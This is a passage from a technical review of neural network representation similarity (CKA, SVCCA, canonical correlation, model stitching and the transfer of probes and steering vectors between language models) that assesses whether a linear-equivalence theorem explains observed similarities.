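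*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) proposed reducing each representation to its leading principal components before applying CCA, and described the method as invariant to affine maps. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that this is true only if the map leaves the retained subspace unchanged. Suppose one model has two uncorrelated features with variances 4 and 1, and a second model has the same features but stretches the weaker one tenfold, so that its variance is 100. If we keep one principal component from each model, we get the first feature from one and the second from the other. These features are uncorrelated, so SVCCA gives 0 even though the models are linearly equivalent.

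CKA compares pairs of inputs. The matrix XXᵀ is a table of the inner products between the embeddings of every two inputs, and YYᵀ is the same table for the other model. Linear CKA, the usual version, is the cosine between the two tables when we read each as one long list of numbers. The same quantity can be written in terms of features:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotations and reflections leave all inner products unchanged, and the division cancels any overall scale.

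| Score | Changes that it ignores | Value for linearly equivalent models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | any invertible linear map | 1 |
| SVCCA | rotations, reflections and overall scale; other linear maps only if the retained subspace stays the same | anything from 0 to 1 |
| Linear CKA | rotations, reflections and overall scale | anything above 0, up to 1 |

### One stretched feature

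Take two models with the same 100 uncorrelated features. In the first model all of them have variance 1, and the second model stretches one of them 100-fold. Then XᵀX is n times the identity, YᵀX is n times a diagonal matrix with entries 100, 1, …, 1, and YᵀY is n times a diagonal matrix with entries 10,000, 1, …, 1. The factors of n cancel, which leaves

CKA = (100² + 99) / (√100 · √(10,000² + 99)) ≈ 10,099 / 100,000 ≈ 0.10

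The mean canonical correlation is 1. If the second model also shrinks the matching coordinate of every unembedding 100-fold, the two models always make the same predictions, yet their CKA is only 0.10, which suggests that they have little in common. Stretching by a factor of 2 instead lowers CKA only to 0.96, and a factor of 10 lowers it to 0.20.

CKA can also be close to 1 when most of the two models' features are uncorrelated. Suppose both models contain the stretched feature, but the other 99 features of one are uncorrelated with those of the other. CKA is then 10,000² / (10,000² + 99), or 0.999999, while the mean canonical correlation is 0.01.

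Kornblith and colleagues explain the difference by writing both scores in terms of principal components. The mean squared canonical correlation sums the squared correlations between the components of one model and those of the other, weighting every pair equally. CKA weights each pair by the variances of its two components. If two models have the same width and we whiten both representations first, CKA equals the mean squared canonical correlation.

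### Whether variance should count

Kornblith and colleagues prefer CKA because they think variance carries information. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its input varies most, so stretching a feature can change what later training produces. They also found that networks trained from different seeds had similar leading principal components. Distances between embeddings depend mostly on these components and have proved useful for tasks such as transferring the style of one picture to another. A score unaffected by stretching doesn't distinguish two networks that match only in their large components from two that match only in their small ones.

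If a similarity score is unchanged by rotations, reflections and uneven stretching of the coordinates, it is unchanged by every invertible linear map. This is because every invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection, followed by a stretching of the separate coordinates, followed by another rotation or reflection.

The main experimental argument for CKA is a test of whether a similarity score can match corresponding layers in separately trained networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer of another copy, which should be the one at the same depth. The match was correct 99.3 per cent of the time with linear CKA, 45.4 per cent with linear regression, and between 1.4 and 15.1 per cent with the variants of CCA. But on transformers all the scores passed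 the test, and the mean squared canonical correlation did slightly better than most of the others.

Nielsen and colleagues (2025) start instead from the model's distribution, and argue that a measure of similarity should ignore exactly those changes to a representation that leave the output distribution the same. For models that score outputs by an inner product, these changes include uneven stretching, as long as the unembeddings compensate. They don't claim that their measure is right for every purpose.

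Their argument is decisive for testing the theorem, which doesn't constrain how much variance a direction has, so a low CKA between two models is no evidence against it. But stretching can matter to someone who plans to compare embeddings by distance or continue training from them. The two positions also coincide for networks that normalise their embeddings to a fixed length during training. If the embeddings are varied enough, two such networks with equal predictions can differ only by a rotation or reflection, so CKA should be 1 as well.

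The layer-matching test has little bearing on the theorem because it mostly compares hidden layers. The last layer before the logits had 64 features for ten classes, so at least 55 of its dimensions had no effect on the predictions. In that layer, Kornblith and colleagues examined which principal components of one network behaved similarly in another. They found a shared subspace of about ten dimensions, close to the nine that ten classes can constrain. We would expect this if the networks agreed only where the labels required it. But neural collapse would also concentrate most of the variance in about nine dimensions, and CKA-style comparisons mainly detect agreement in high-variance dimensions.

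### High scores for unrelated models

With too few inputs, CCA finds perfect agreement between any two networks. After we subtract the mean, each feature is a list of n numbers that sum to zero, and at most n − 1 such lists can be linearly independent. If each model has n − 1 independent features, every such list is a weighted sum of that model's features, so all the canonical correlations are 1. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that any score unchanged by invertible linear maps gives the same value to all representations whose rank equals the number of inputs.

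The problem shrinks slowly as the number of inputs grows. For two unrelated random representations of n inputs, the mean squared canonical correlation is on average the larger width divided by n − 1. Two random representations of width 768 would score 0.38 on 2,000 inputs and 0.008 on 100,000. This also gives wide layers an advantage over narrow ones, which may partly explain why CCA did so badly at matching the layers of image classifiers. CCA did well on the transformers in the same study, which had layers of equal width.

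Noisy dimensions can raise or lower the mean canonical correlation. Roeder and colleagues note that most of the variance in a learned representation tends to lie in a few dimensions, and that the rest can produce spuriously high correlations. This happens when there are few inputs. When there are many, noise lowers the mean instead. For example, if 10 of 100 dimensions agree and the other 90 contain independent noise, the mean canonical correlation is 0.1. SVCCA avoids both problems by discarding the components with little variance. But it may discard a direction that affects the predictions, because the unembeddings can be large along a direction in which the embeddings hardly vary.

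CKA has its own bias in small samples. The diagonal of the table XXᵀ contains the inner product of each embedding with itself, which is never negative. Even unrelated models share this pattern, and it dominates the tables when there are many more features than inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random data. When both representations have d features, it simplifies to

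CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1)

which is 0.28 for a width of 768 and 2,000 inputs. In one experiment, they compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Over this range, the general form of the approximation rises from 0.07 to 0.71. A debiased version of CKA, which removes the contribution of the diagonal, correctly found no similarity.

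Murphy and colleagues then compared two image classifiers with recordings of brain activity from people viewing the same pictures. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures hardly changed ordinary CKA, but debiased CKA fell to zero. With the correct pairing, debiased CKA showed a small similarity between the classifiers and brain scans (fMRI), and none between the classifiers and magnetic recordings (MEG). Without the shuffled comparison, the ordinary scores would have looked like evidence that the classifiers and the brain represent pictures similarly.

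Shuffling can also be used to correct a score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calibrates a score against the values it takes when the inputs of one model are randomly reordered. On simulated data with 1,024 inputs and a range of widths, the calibrated CKA closely matched the debiased version. Calibration needs no separate derivation for each score, so it also works for scores with no known correction.

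Outliers can distort CKA even when there are plenty of inputs. For example, two unrelated models, each with 100 random features, have a CKA of about 0.09 on 1,000 inputs. If one input's embedding is ten times the typical length in both models, CKA rises to about 0.48, because that input's squared length makes up a large part of both tables. Murphy and colleagues also cite Davari and co-authors, who showed that moving a subset of the embeddings can change CKA by an arbitrary amount without changing what the network does.

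*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) similarly moved part of a representation while keeping the classes linearly separable, and CKA fell as the distance grew. The paper treats this as a defect because the classes remain as easy to separate as before. By the theorem's standard, however, the two representations are different. If some embeddings move and others stay, usually no single linear map relates the old positions to the new ones, and with fixed unembeddings the probabilities usually change too. A score for linear equivalence should therefore respond to such a move, but a few inputs shouldn't determine the result.

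CKA values are also hard to compare between papers. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that variants of CKA give different results on the same data, depending on how they measure similarity between inputs, whether they correct for bias, and whether they report a cosine or an angle. CKA values also depend on the dataset, and *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that how well they carry over from one dataset to another depends most on the models' training objective. For linearly equivalent models, the mean canonical correlation would be 1 on every dataset, because the theorem gives the same matrix for all inputs. CKA could still vary, since the variances differ between datasets.

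### The experiments of 2020

Roeder and colleagues tested their theorem with CCA in three settings, ranging from a simulation built to satisfy its assumptions to published language models.

In the simulation, the inputs came from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, with 18 classes arranged radially and 20 more input dimensions of noise. To make the model family well-specified, Roeder and colleagues first trained one network on these classes and used it to generate new labels. They then trained two networks of the same architecture on the new labels, each with a two-dimensional embedding. The mean canonical correlation rose to nearly its maximum within about 4,000 training steps.

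This shows that training can reach the predicted relation under favourable conditions. The paper doesn't make clear whether the labels were random draws from the first network's probabilities or its most likely label. In the second case, each input has one certain label and no model minimises the loss. The arrangement of the classes also helps, because neighbouring classes share a boundary in the input space, which encourages both networks to place them side by side. The classes of photographs that Nielsen and colleagues used had no such natural order, and some of their clusters changed places between runs.

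The next experiment used contrastive predictive coding on CIFAR-10. The network saw a patch from the top half of a photograph and had to pick out the matching patch from the bottom half, with patches from other photographs as decoys. Both f and g were fully connected networks with three layers, 256 hidden units per layer and an output of 64 dimensions. Roeder and colleagues trained pairs of such networks and varied one thing at a time:

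| What changed | Effect on the linear similarity of the two networks |
|---|---|
| Number of training steps | increased during training |
| Amount of training data | increased with more data |
| Hidden units per layer, from 64 to 8,192 | increased with more units |

They repeated the comparisons of data and network size with five pairs of models. The output had 64 dimensions throughout, so the larger networks didn't get higher scores merely by having wider embeddings.

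We would expect all three trends if better training brings the two networks' predictions closer together. But Roeder and colleagues didn't measure how close the predictions were, which is the quantity that connects the trends to the theorem. The effect of network size also has at least one other possible explanation. Kornblith and colleagues had already found that wider image classifiers learn more similar representations in their hidden layers, where the theorem doesn't apply. Whatever causes that similarity could also affect the last layer.

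For the language models, Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through each of the four published versions of GPT-2. They collected the vectors from the last hidden layer and three earlier layers, reduced them to 16, 64, 256 or 768 principal components, and averaged the canonical correlations over all pairs of models. The last layers were much more alike across models than the earlier ones, which Roeder and colleagues interpreted as agreement with the theory.

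However, the theorem doesn't predict this result, because it compares models of equal width and the four models have widths from 768 to 1,600. Extended linear equivalence can relate models of different width, but it doesn't apply either, because it requires the models to make the same predictions. Two models with the same predictions would have logits of nearly the same rank, but Carlini and colleagues measured a rank for the largest GPT-2 that is about twice that of the smallest.

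The comparison between layers is also uneven. The four models have different depths, so their earlier layers have no obvious counterparts, whereas their last layers all feed the same vocabulary. The theorem doesn't cover hidden layers, so it doesn't imply that they should be less similar than the last one. A high score for the last layers still shows that models of different sizes trained on the same kind of text share many of their main directions of variation. This could be because they make roughly similar predictions, but the experiment can't distinguish this from other causes.

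### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have compared many more language models, mostly with CKA. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) comes closest to the theorem's setting. It trained language models on sequences from formal grammars with 30 random seeds, which gives 435 pairs with the same architecture and data. It used linear CKA because a network may carry out the same computation after its hidden units are permuted or rotated. Linear CKA is too strict for the last layer, since linearly equivalent models can also differ by uneven stretching. The paper compares corresponding components of the networks, most of which the theorem doesn't address. CKA also doesn't identify which features two models share, as the paper notes.

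*Logic Before Language* (2026) trained language models from three seeds on 10 billion tokens each. Within each model, it computed the CKA between every two layers, and it then correlated these tables of values between seeds. The correlation was above 0.99, so the models' representations change from layer to layer in much the same pattern. But this doesn't show that the embeddings themselves are similar between models, because two models could have identical tables even if no layer of one had anything in common with any layer of the other.

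Other studies compare models that can't satisfy the theorem's premise of equal predictions. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) computed linear CKA for all 91 pairs of 14 language models, using the vector at the last token of each problem, and checked the results with SVCCA. It grouped the problems by how many models solved them, and separated early layers from those in which a probe could predict whether the answer would be correct. According to its title, the models agree on representations but disagree on reasoning. Such a combination would be consistent with the theorem, but would show that representations can be similar, as measured by CKA, for reasons the theorem doesn't cover.

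*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models trained on different languages. The models share an architecture but have separate vocabularies, so they have no output labels in common and the theorem doesn't apply to them. The study computed linear CKA on translated sentence pairs for 36 pairs of languages. As a control, it shuffled the sentences on one side, which preserves the statistics of both languages but breaks the match in meaning. Only the gap between the matched and shuffled scores counts as evidence of shared meaning. The same control would also improve tests within one language by removing the agreement that comes from having too few inputs.

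Nelson and colleagues' comparison of two Pythia-160M copies is more relevant than any of these, because the copies have the same width and vocabulary. We would also need the logit distance between the two copies to judge whether the error left by the best linear map is larger or smaller than we would expect from the theorem.

### Results that would count against the theorem's relevance

We can use measurements to test whether the theorem explains any of the similarity between real networks. No similarity score can refute the theorem or the bound relating logit distance to canonical correlation, because both are mathematically proven. If two diverse models of equal width made exactly the same predictions and still had a mean canonical correlation below 1, we would look for a numerical error.

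A direct test would involve training several language models with the same width, vocabulary and data but different seeds, then comparing their last embeddings on new text. The comparison would use far more token positions than dimensions, include a shuffled control, and keep all principal components. The results for each pair of models would include both the mean canonical correlation and the logit distance.

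If the logit distances were large and the correlations low, the theorem would be true but irrelevant to these models, because training wouldn't bring them close enough to satisfying its premise. High correlations at large logit distances would also count against the theorem as an explanation, since its bound doesn't guarantee similarity there. The similarity would need another cause, such as the way gradient descent learns from the data. Such a cause would be more likely if pairs with closer logits were no more alike than other pairs, or if hidden layers were just as similar as the last one. The theorem would be a more plausible explanation if the correlation rose steadily as the logit distance fell, in networks that differed in little else.

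A test of the theorem should also include the unembeddings. CCA fits a separate map to them, but the theorem makes the stronger prediction that one matrix determines the maps for both embeddings and unembeddings. A researcher could fit A to the embeddings alone and check how well A⁻ᵀ maps one model's unembedding differences to the other's. If A⁻ᵀ did no better than it does after the tokens are shuffled, the embeddings would not be similar in the way the theorem describes, even if their canonical correlation were high.

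## Testing the prediction with model stitching and linear maps between models

Model stitching directly tests whether one network could use another's representation, which a similarity score doesn't measure. We use a small trainable layer to connect the first layers of one trained network, the sender, to the remaining layers of another, the receiver, and keep everything else fixed.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, measure the result by a stitching penalty. Let r be the sender's layers, h the receiver's remaining layers, and s the joining layer, which comes from a family of simple functions such as linear maps. The penalty is

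min_s L(h ∘ s ∘ r) − L(receiver)

where L is the loss or the error rate. A penalty of 3 percentage points in error means that the receiver loses 3 points of accuracy when the sender's layers replace its own.

### What the theorem predicts

Suppose two models are linearly equivalent, with f = Af′, and we stitch f′ into the other model at the last representation. All that remains of the receiver is the inner product with its unembeddings. If the joining layer multiplies by A, the logits are

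(Af′(x))ᵀg(y) = f(x)ᵀg(y)

which are exactly the receiver's own. The penalty therefore can't be above zero, and it is exactly zero if the receiver already minimises the loss. The inverse of A does the same job in the opposite direction.

The theorem makes no prediction about earlier layers, as the example of the cubed coordinates showed. Failure to stitch those layers is therefore not evidence against the theorem, and successful stitching needs another explanation.

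Inferring that two models have similar representations because stitching succeeds is harder. For example, two models could predict four equally common labels: cat, dog, truck and boat. The first has a two-dimensional embedding (u, v), where u separates animals from vehicles and v separates cat from dog and truck from boat. Its unembeddings are 5(1, 1), 5(1, −1), 5(−1, 1) and 5(−1, −1), and its loss is about 0.0001. The second has only the feature u, with unembeddings 5, 5, −5 and −5. It can't separate cat from dog or truck from boat, so its loss is about log 2, or 0.69.

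If we stitch the two-feature model into the one-feature model, the joining layer can drop v and reproduce the receiver perfectly. In the other direction, it would have to compute v from u, which is impossible. The best it can do is set v to zero, which gives a penalty of 0.69. Someone who ran only the first experiment would find no penalty and might conclude that the models had the same representation. The theorem predicts success in both directions, so a test has to include both.

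Even then, successful stitching is evidence only about the features that the receivers use. Bansal and colleagues give the example of adding 1,000 random coordinates to a representation. This lowers its CKA with the original, but a joining layer can discard the added coordinates. They consider this an advantage of stitching, and it is one here too, because the theorem also covers only the dimensions that affect the output.

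### Matching activations or matching outputs

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) found in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* that a single affine layer can be enough to join convolutional networks that differ only in their initial weights. There are two main ways to fit such a layer. Direct matching minimises the distance between the layer's output, s(r(x)), and the receiver's own activations on the same input. Task loss matching minimises the loss of the stitched network, measured against either the true labels or the receiver's predictions.

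Direct matching can be too strict, because it penalises errors in dimensions that the receiver does not use, or too lenient, because it may give too little weight to a low-variance dimension that matters. Suppose the receiver's activations have a variance of 100 in a direction that its later layers do not use and 1 in a direction that determines the label. A map that predicts the first perfectly and the second not at all explains 99 per cent of the variance but gives a useless classifier.

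Task loss matching has a more serious problem at the last layer. Let S be the matrix of the joining layer. The stitched logits are

(Sf′(x))ᵀg(y) = f′(x)ᵀ(Sᵀg(y))

so the stitched network is a linear classifier on the sender's embeddings, with Sᵀg(y) as the weights for label y. If the receiver's k − 1 unembedding differences are linearly independent, which requires k ≤ d + 1, we can choose S to produce any classifier we like. Fitting S to the labels then amounts to training a new linear probe on the sender, and the receiver has no influence on the result. This applies to a ten-class classifier with 512 features and to ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

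The test is more informative for language models because they have far more labels than dimensions. With 50,000 tokens and a width of 768, a new unembedding matrix would have 38.4 million entries, whereas S has 589,824. The loss can then be low only if the receiver's token vectors are close to a linear transform of vectors that would suit the sender.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the error after stitching in terms of kernel alignment, the kind of similarity that CKA measures. But low alignment doesn't imply a large error. The two models that differed by one feature stretched 100-fold had a CKA of 0.10, yet they would stitch together at the last layer without loss.

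### Stitching image classifiers

Bansal and colleagues credit model stitching to Lenc and Vedaldi, who showed in 2015 that certain early layers of a network trained to recognise places were compatible with AlexNet, an image classifier. Bansal and colleagues extended the method to networks that differed in their random seed, training data, width or training task. Most of their experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The joining layer applied the same linear map at every position in the image, between two normalisation steps.

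Networks trained from different seeds could be stitched at every layer with at most about 3 points of extra error. A network trained with labels and one trained by self-supervision, without labels, could be stitched with at most about 5 points of extra error. Replacing a network's early layers with those of a wider network, or of one trained on more data or for longer, could improve its accuracy. CKA between networks trained from different seeds was inconsistent and sometimes fell to zero.

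As a control, they stitched untrained networks into trained ones. The stitched networks performed much worse than the original trained networks, especially when joined at late layers, so the joining layer wasn't powerful enough to build good features out of random ones. This rules out the joining layer's power as a trivial explanation for successful stitching between trained networks, but it doesn't establish that two trained networks have the same features.

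High accuracy after stitching may not show that two layers hold the same representation. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) stitched a late layer of the sender into a much earlier layer of the receiver in small ResNets and still got high accuracy, though layers so far apart are unlikely to represent the input in the same way. They suggested that the joining layer finds different inputs for the receiver that happen to produce the right answers.

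### Stitching representations that have nothing in common

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built cases in which the sender and receiver demonstrably rely on different information. They put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds and trained some networks to classify by colour and others by shape. They then fitted the joining layer on images in which colour and shape both indicated the label. At every layer, stitching the colour network into the shape network gave higher accuracy than the shape network achieved alone.

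The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain coloured images and stitched it into a receiver network trained on grey digits, using only coloured images to fit and test the joining layer. Accuracy was 100 per cent at every layer, compared with 99 per cent for the receiver on its own digits.

They repeated the experiment with ResNet-50 networks. "Stylized" means a version of ImageNet with altered textures that force a network to rely on shape. The random clusters are artificial activations made by adding noise to one random vector per class. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

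| Sender | Receiver | Stitch before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before the classifier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Stylized | 58.4 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized | ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Random clusters | ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

The baseline is the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except in the first row, where it is the Stylized network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

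When the models are stitched just before the classifier, the algebra of the last layer explains the results. None of these receivers has more than d + 1 labels, so the joining layer can form whatever linear classifier suits the sender. The ImageNet sender reaches 74.3 per cent, close to its own accuracy of 76.1 per cent. The Stylized sender reaches 49.2 per cent, compared with its own 56.2 per cent on stylized images. Random clusters reach 100 per cent because they are easy to separate.

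The same algebra doesn't cover earlier layers, where stitching from random clusters also works. Smith and colleagues attribute this to clustering. If the sender's classes form well-separated groups, the joining layer only has to move each group to a region the receiver maps to the right label. Accuracy fell when they added more noise to the clusters. They could also stitch a digit classifier to itself so that it labeled every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on, and this worked especially well at later layers.

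These results limit what we can conclude from Bansal and colleagues' small stitching penalties. At late layers, any sender with well-separated classes may succeed. Untrained networks are a weaker control at early layers, because their penalty is lower there. The middle layers seem the most informative, but the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, accept the objection and propose a stricter test. They first confirmed that the problem also occurs with direct matching, not just when fitting with labels. One of their senders had learned to classify photographs by a coloured pixel that gave away the class, yet under direct matching it appeared highly similar to a normal classifier at deep layers. We would expect this if neural collapse had occurred in both networks, because a linear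 map and a shift could then match their ten class centres.

Their remedy changes the images used to fit the joining layer. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations nearly match those for the original. They then fit the joining layer to the receiver's response to this artificial image and test it on real photographs. If the receiver relies on the same features as the sender, it should respond to both images alike. If it relies on features the sender doesn't use, the fit will be poor. With this method, agreement between the pixel-based sender and the normal classifier fell to chance in the deeper layers, while networks that differed only in random seed remained much more alike.

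The new test is a reasonable way to check whether two networks use the same information. But passing it requires more than the theorem guarantees, because two classifiers can give the same outputs on every photograph and different outputs on images made from noise. Athanasiadis and colleagues' results cover only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check those results against.

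### Reading one language model through another's output layer

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, applied the last-layer test to 34 pairs of language models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. They ran 4,000 texts through both models in each pair, then used least squares, with a small penalty on the size of the coefficients, to fit a linear map from the final hidden states of one model (the sender) to those of the other (the receiver). This is direct matching, so the fit did not use any information about whether the output was correct. They then generated text by passing the mapped states to the receiver's unmodified output layer.

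The models often differed in width and vocabulary. Qwen2.5-7B has a width of 3,584 and Llama-3-8B has a width of 4,096, and they share about 64 per cent of their combined vocabulary. Where two models divided a text into different tokens, Gorbett and Jana paired each token from one model with the other model's first token that ends at or after the same character.

The table shows percentage accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Each figure has a standard error of up to 5 points, and guessing would give 25%.

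| Stronger model | Weaker model | Stronger alone | Weaker alone | Stronger model, weaker's output layer | Weaker model, stronger's output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | 70 | 58 | 68 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | 70 | 42 | 69 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-270M | 70 | 22 | 68 | 21 |
| Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | 58 | 42 | 58 | 36 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gemma-3-270M | 58 | 22 | 49 | 20 |

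Gorbett and Jana conclude that the sending model's ability is the limiting factor. Qwen keeps nearly all of its accuracy when it answers through the output layer of Gemma-3-270M, even though Gemma-3-270M on its own does no better than guessing.

This result is good evidence for linear equivalence between the directions that stand for particular next tokens, but against it between the two models' embeddings. If the map had turned Qwen's embeddings into Gemma's, the stitched model would have given Gemma's answers and scored about 22. It scored 68, so the mapped embeddings differ from Gemma's on these questions. The map does seem to match the next-token directions. It could learn these from all the other positions in the texts, where both models often predict the same token. Multiple-choice questions test only a few of these directions, because only four letters count as answers.

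Open-ended writing, which uses many more tokens, was harder. Two language models rated the responses to 100 instructions on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Sender | Receiver | Tokens that match on the same text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | 93% | 4.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo | Qwen2.5-14B | 67% | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-Nemo | 67% | 1.9 |
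| Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-27B | 23% | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | 100% | 1.8 |

On their own, Qwen2.5-14B scored 6.7 and Llama-3-8B scored 7.1, so even the best pairs lost about a third of their quality. Among 23 pairs of larger models, the score correlated at 0.90 with the share of matching tokens. We would expect this correlation because the theorem needs shared labels. But different tokenizers also degrade the data for fitting the map, because the paired states may be predicting different pieces of text. Tokenizers also can't explain why Mistral-Nemo works as a sender to Qwen2.5-14B but fails as a receiver.

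Another experiment, by Gorbett and Jana, is weak evidence that linear alignment is limited to the last one or two layers. They mapped middle layers of Qwen to middle layers of Llama, and accuracy fell to zero. However, they sent the mapped states straight to Llama's output layer, skipping the layers in between, and Llama's own middle states might fail the same test. The paper also reports an error of about 10⁻¹² for every fit. This can't be the error in predicting the receiving model's states, because an exact fit at the last layer would have reproduced that model's answers.

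If one matrix related two models' embeddings exactly, we could find it from any sufficiently varied set of texts. Gorbett and Jana tested this with commercial and open models that turn whole texts into vectors. They trained a linear classifier on one model's vectors, then applied it to another model's vectors after mapping them into the first model's space. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries sorted by topic, accuracy was about 99 per cent when they fitted the map on the same kind of text. When they fitted it on Wikipedia and film reviews, accuracy was between 54 and 80 per cent for three pairs of models. The map only partly carries over to new text, so the linear relation between these models is approximate.

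The kind of text also matters when researchers compare language models directly. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that alignment just before the output was highest on natural sentences and fell to 0.38 on lists of words and 0.31 on lists of made-up words. The accuracy of linear prediction from one model to another followed the same pattern. This would fit the theorem if the models' predictions were also closer on natural sentences than on the lists, which we could check by measuring logit distances.

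### Carrying probes and steering vectors between models

An early attempt to stitch language models at hidden layers gave unreliable results. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) joined GPT-2 medium to GPT-2 base and measured how well the stitched model classified film reviews. Only three of 11 random seeds beat guessing, reaching roughly 70 per cent accuracy when the join was near the top.

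Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, had more success with pairs of models from the same family, which share a tokenizer but differ in size and width. They fitted one affine map from the smaller model to the larger and another in the opposite direction, using direct matching and an added penalty on the maps for failing to undo each other. Unlike Gorbett and Jana, they ran the receiver's remaining layers on the mapped states. The table gives the average loss per token.

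| Smaller model (layer) | Larger model (layer) | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M (3) | Pythia-160M (4) | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small (6) | GPT-2 medium (10) | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B (20) | Gemma-2-9B (33) | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to those of the original models, which is fair for GPT-2 but too generous for Gemma. The smaller GPT-2 predicts almost as well through the larger model's upper layers as through its own. When the smaller Gemma feeds the larger one, the loss is 0.92 higher than the larger model's own, so perplexity is 2.5 times as high. In the other direction the factor is 1.2, as we might expect if the larger model has most of the smaller one's features and some that the smaller one lacks.

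Mapping the smaller model's states into the larger model's wider space and back raised the smaller model's loss by less than 1 per cent. This isn't evidence that the models' representations are similar, because the larger model never processes the mapped states, and any map into a wider space can be undone if it keeps all the dimensions separate.

The upward map, with matrix U, and the downward map, with matrix D, also transfer individual directions. A steering vector v, which researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour, becomes Uv in the larger model. To reuse a probe with weights w, Chen and colleagues map the larger model's states down and then apply the probe, which is the same as using the weights Dᵀw on the original states. If the two models had equal widths and D were the exact inverse of U, these would be the rules from linear equivalence, where A transforms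 differences between representations and A⁻ᵀ transforms probe weights.

Probes transferred from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M had about the same average accuracy on eight classification tasks as probes trained on Pythia-160M. Sparse autoencoders transferred less well. In the Gemma pair, the share of unexplained variance doubled from 0.21 to 0.42, partly because a transferred autoencoder can represent only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. In the Pythia pair, training that started from a transferred autoencoder still needed 30 to 50 per cent less computation to reach high accuracy. In GPT-2, features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred more consistently than features that respond to meaning.

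Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, compare behavioural directions across models from different families, whose widths and tokenizers don't match. They project every model's hidden states into one shared set of coordinates, defined by anchors, and compare the directions there instead of fitting a map for each pair of models.

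Chen and colleagues tested steering with vectors that make Gemma answer English prompts in another language. The table shows the percentage of 163 responses that were in the intended language when the model was steered with either its own vector or one transferred from the other model.

| Language | Gemma-2-2B, own vector | Gemma-2-2B, transferred | Gemma-2-9B, own vector | Gemma-2-9B, transferred |
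|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |

The French result for the larger model shows that a model's own vector isn't always a reliable benchmark. Even so, the transferred vectors work well for German and almost never work for Czech. Transfer tended to work better for languages more common in OpenWebText, the mostly English web text that Chen and colleagues used to fit the maps. Errors in a direction that is rarely active on this text add little to the least-squares loss, so a map with a low average error can still fail for the concept someone wants to transfer.

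## The shared-optimum argument for convergence across modalities

Stitching experiments mostly join networks that take the same kind of input. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge to a shared statistical model of the world, even when the networks are trained on different modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text). The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and captions correspond to the shadows, and the world is their common cause.

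Huh and colleagues describe a representation by its kernel, the same table of inner products that CKA compares. This lets us compare an image model with a language model. For n captioned images, each model produces an n × n table, and the entries of the two tables correspond.

### Comparing the neighbours of images and captions

The main evidence is a mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each of n image-caption pairs, we list the k other pairs with the closest image embeddings and the k other pairs with the closest caption embeddings. The score is the average share of entries the two lists have in common. It is 1 if the lists always match, and averages k/(n − 1) for unrelated models.

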